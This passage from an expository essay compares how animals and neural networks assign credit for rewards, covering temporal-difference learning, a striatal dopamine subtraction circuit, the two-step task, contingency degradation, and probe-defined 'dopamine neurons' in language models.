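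*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* provides further evidence that animals learn by looking back from a reward to what preceded it. Mice learned more from each reward when rewards were further apart, in proportion to the time between them. They needed the same total training time even when the number of experiences in that time varied 20-fold. A standard TD model with a fixed learning rate would learn about ten times as much from ten times as many rewards. Its learning rate could be made to depend on the interval, but the basic theory doesn't require this.

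### A circuit that subtracts

Dopamine neurons could carry a TD error only if something in the brain calculated it. Watabe-Uchida, Eshel and Uchida wrote in *Neural circuitry of reward prediction error* (2017) that it was still unclear how these neurons calculated the difference between expected and actual reward. Campbell, Ra and colleagues propose an answer in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025).

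*Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) describes experiments in which Campbell and colleagues replaced the usual water reward with direct stimulation of dopamine fibres, which avoids activating the other brain areas that respond to water. Mice smelled an odour and then received the stimulation. As they learned, D1 medium spiny neurons in the striatum became more active in response to the odour. When the researchers stimulated these neurons, the dopamine neurons fired in a burst and then went quiet.

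A burst followed by a delayed pause works as a subtraction. If the D1 neurons' activity represents value, the dopamine neurons receive the current value with a plus sign and the value from a moment ago with a minus sign:

dopamine response ≈ γ × V(now) − V(a moment ago).

Suppose γ is 0.95. When the value jumps from 0.45 to 0.80, the response is 0.76 − 0.45 = +0.31. If the value then stays at 0.80, the response is 0.76 − 0.80 = −0.04. The relative strength of the burst and the pause would set γ, so it might affect how long an animal will wait for a reward. The same response appeared in mice with no odour training, which suggests that the circuit does not have to learn to subtract.

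Vijay Namboodiri, who proposed ANCCR, told Mesa that these findings do not "totally rule out" his model, because it also compares the current state with the previous one. Kauê Costa, who was not involved in the study, pointed out that the researchers measured facial expressions, not choices. His objection applies to most of the evidence in this dispute. In the odour and tone experiments, the mouse got its reward whatever it did, so none of its actions had a contrast above zero. These experiments test how animals connect cues with rewards. Testing how animals credit their own actions requires tasks in which those actions affect the reward.

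### The two-step task

Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced such a task in 2011, and researchers have since given versions of it to people, rodents and networks. The agent chooses A or B. Choice A usually leads to state X and choice B usually leads to state Y, but 30% of the time each leads to the other state. The agent then gets a reward with a probability that depends on the state and changes slowly.

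Suppose an agent values both states at 0.5 and moves an estimate one-fifth of the way towards each new result. It chooses A, lands in Y by chance, and gets a reward. A simple learner credits the choice it made, so its estimate for A rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and it repeats A. A planner credits state Y, whose estimate rises to 0.6, and then works out the value of each choice:

- A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53
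- B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

The planner switches to B because B is the better way to reach Y. Hindsight credit leads to the same conclusion. If an agent chooses A half the time, only 30% of arrivals in Y follow A, so the credit factor for A is 1 − 0.5 / 0.3 = −0.67.

| After choosing A | Simple learner's next choice | Planner's next choice |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives in X, reward | A | A |
| Arrives in X, no reward | B | B |
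| Arrives in Y, reward | A | B |
| Arrives in Y, no reward | B | A |

People's choices are usually a mixture of the two patterns.

Wang and colleagues (2018) trained a recurrent network on this task with an actor–critic method and then froze its weights. The network could still adapt to new reward probabilities because its activations carried information from one trial to the next. Its choices followed the planner's pattern, although the algorithm that trained it did no planning. Wang and colleagues suggested that the brain may work similarly, with dopamine slowly training the connections of the prefrontal cortex until activity there is enough for fast learning.

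Akam and colleagues (2015) had already warned that simpler strategies can produce the planner's pattern. One is a fixed rule of choosing A if the last trial ended in X with a reward or in Y without one, and choosing B otherwise. This rule matches every row of the planner's column but contains no estimate of where A and B lead. An animal could learn it over thousands of trials, and so could a network trained for a long time on the same layout. The usual analysis of whether the agent repeats its choice wouldn't distinguish this rule from planning.

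We can distinguish the rule from planning by changing the layout so that A usually leads to Y. The agent first makes some trips without rewards, which show it only the new layout. When rewards return, a planner that has just been rewarded in Y should choose A, while an agent with the fixed rule will choose B. A network trained on both layouts may have learned a separate rule for each, so the test should include a layout that was not in its training.

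The language-model experiments by Demircan and colleagues leave this question open, because neither of the learning models they compared with Llama 3 70B plans. Simple learning and planning may also not be the only possibilities. Fang and Rajan compared their maze-solving transformer with ordinary Q-learning, giving both the same record of exploration. Q-learning did worse from places visited only after the last reward in the record, because no value had passed back to them. The transformer could often find its way back from these places by reversing the moves it had seen. Fang and Rajan concluded that it used neither standard Q-learning nor standard planning.

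### Giving rewards for nothing

Contingency degradation also reduces learned actions. In 1980, Lynn Hammond trained thirsty rats to press a lever for water, then made water just as likely when they did not press. The rats pressed much less. An animal acting from habit might have kept pressing for some time.

Qian and colleagues gave the cue version of the test to recurrent networks with at most 50 hidden units. The networks received only the odours and rewards, and learned to predict value from TD errors. After training on the original task, they continued training on one of the two versions with extra water. Their TD errors at odour A closely matched the dopamine responses of the mice, although the networks were not given a representation of the time between trials. The larger networks developed activations that resembled the states in the researchers' handmade model.

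To test whether an agent credits its own action, we could make the door open 80% of the time whether or not the agent has the key. The difference in expected reward between taking the key and leaving it would fall from 0.70 to zero. But an agent that kept taking the key would then lose nothing, so we would learn little from its behaviour. If picking up the key also reduced the reward by 0.05, the difference would fall from 0.65 to −0.05, and the agent would have a reason to stop.

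We could also adapt the warning odour by ringing a bell at the start of some runs to signal that the door will open 80% of the time, with or without the key. An agent that has learned what the key is for should leave it when the bell rings and take it otherwise. If it stops taking the key in both cases, it has probably learned only that rewards are common.

For a network with frozen weights, this tests whether it can revise credit from experience in its memory or prompt. If the network is still training, the result depends on how many new runs it gets. A fair comparison with an animal should therefore report how quickly each changes and what mechanism it uses to learn.

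### What does the learning

A synapse can respond to the activity of the two neurons it connects and to nearby chemicals such as dopamine. As far as anyone knows, it has no access to the exact effect that changing its strength would have on the animal's final choice. Backpropagation calculates the equivalent effect for each weight in an artificial neural network.

Suppose a mouse presses a lever for a reward while a fly buzzes past. The reward strengthens the active synapses involved in pressing and those involved in hearing the fly. Over many trials, the changes to the hearing synapses cancel out, as the credit for irrelevant actions does. With backpropagation, a connection that carries only the sound of the fly and doesn't affect the press gets a derivative of zero on the first trial. This gives backpropagation an advantage in structural credit assignment, but not in temporal credit assignment.

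Qian and colleagues trained their networks with backpropagation, yet the networks' TD errors matched dopamine signals in mice. A close match between a network's signals and an animal's may only mean that both have learned to predict the same rewards, so it doesn't show that they learn in the same way.

The comparison is less direct when a model's weights are frozen. A language model that adapts to rewards in its prompt stores what it has learned in its activations, and loses it when the conversation ends. Fang and Rajan distinguish an outer loop, in which training changes the weights, from an inner loop, in which the trained network learns a new task. Animals also have fast and slow learning, but their synapses keep changing throughout life, so an experimenter can't easily separate the two. The mice that Jeong and colleagues studied were still affected days later by rewards that had followed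 a different tone. To look for the same effect in a language model, we would have to either continue its training or put several days of experience into one prompt, and these are quite different experiments.

### "Dopamine neurons" in a language model

The "dopamine neurons" that Xu and colleagues found in language models resemble biological ones in that their activations help predict TD errors. The models also have a rough parallel to the circuit that Campbell and colleagues describe. When Xu and colleagues set the top 20% of value neurons in earlier layers to zero, the peaks and dips of one dopamine neuron moved to different places in the answer. Setting the same number of random neurons to zero had little effect on the peaks and dips.

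But Xu and colleagues define their dopamine neurons by TD errors. They train a probe to predict TD errors and call the activations it relies on most dopamine neurons, so any network from which a probe can predict TD errors will have them. Neuroscientists can instead identify a dopamine neuron by its chemistry and then ask what its activity represents. Qian and colleagues, for instance, used mice with a genetic marker for dopamine neurons. The activity of those neurons could have turned out not to match TD errors, and the dispute with Jeong and colleagues is about whether it does.

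| | In an animal | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers identify them | Chemistry and location | Large weights in a trained probe |
| What they respond to | Surprising cues and rewards, within a fraction of a second | Paragraphs that change the measured chance of success |
| Where the signal goes | To synapses across large areas | To later layers of the same network |
| What it changes | The strength of connections, and so later behaviour | The rest of the current answer |

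The measurements also differ. Xu and colleagues rescale each neuron's activation by its average and spread over the model's whole answer, including text that comes after the step in question. A midbrain neuron's response can depend only on what has happened so far. They then average over each paragraph, by analogy with how neuroscientists average firing over a period of time. Xu and colleagues also expect that their probes may need retraining if the language model's policy changes a lot, whereas an animal's dopamine neurons remain dopamine neurons as it learns.

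Xu and colleagues say that their neurons are coordinates chosen by supervised probing, not biological cell types, though the analogy can guide experiments. Calling these neurons "TD-error predictors" would describe the evidence more accurately.

The most important difference is in the last row of the table. Dopamine helps an animal assign credit by changing what the animal does next time. To test whether an activation in a language model has a similar role, we could copy the experiments that replace a reward with stimulation. The model would make a series of choices in one prompt, without rewards. Only after it chose one particular option would we set the activation to the level it normally reaches after a pleasant surprise, and we would return it to normal before the next choice. If the activation assigns credit, the model should come to prefer that option and keep preferring it for the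 rest of the prompt. Repeating the experiment with an equally large change to an unrelated activation would show whether any disturbance has the same effect.
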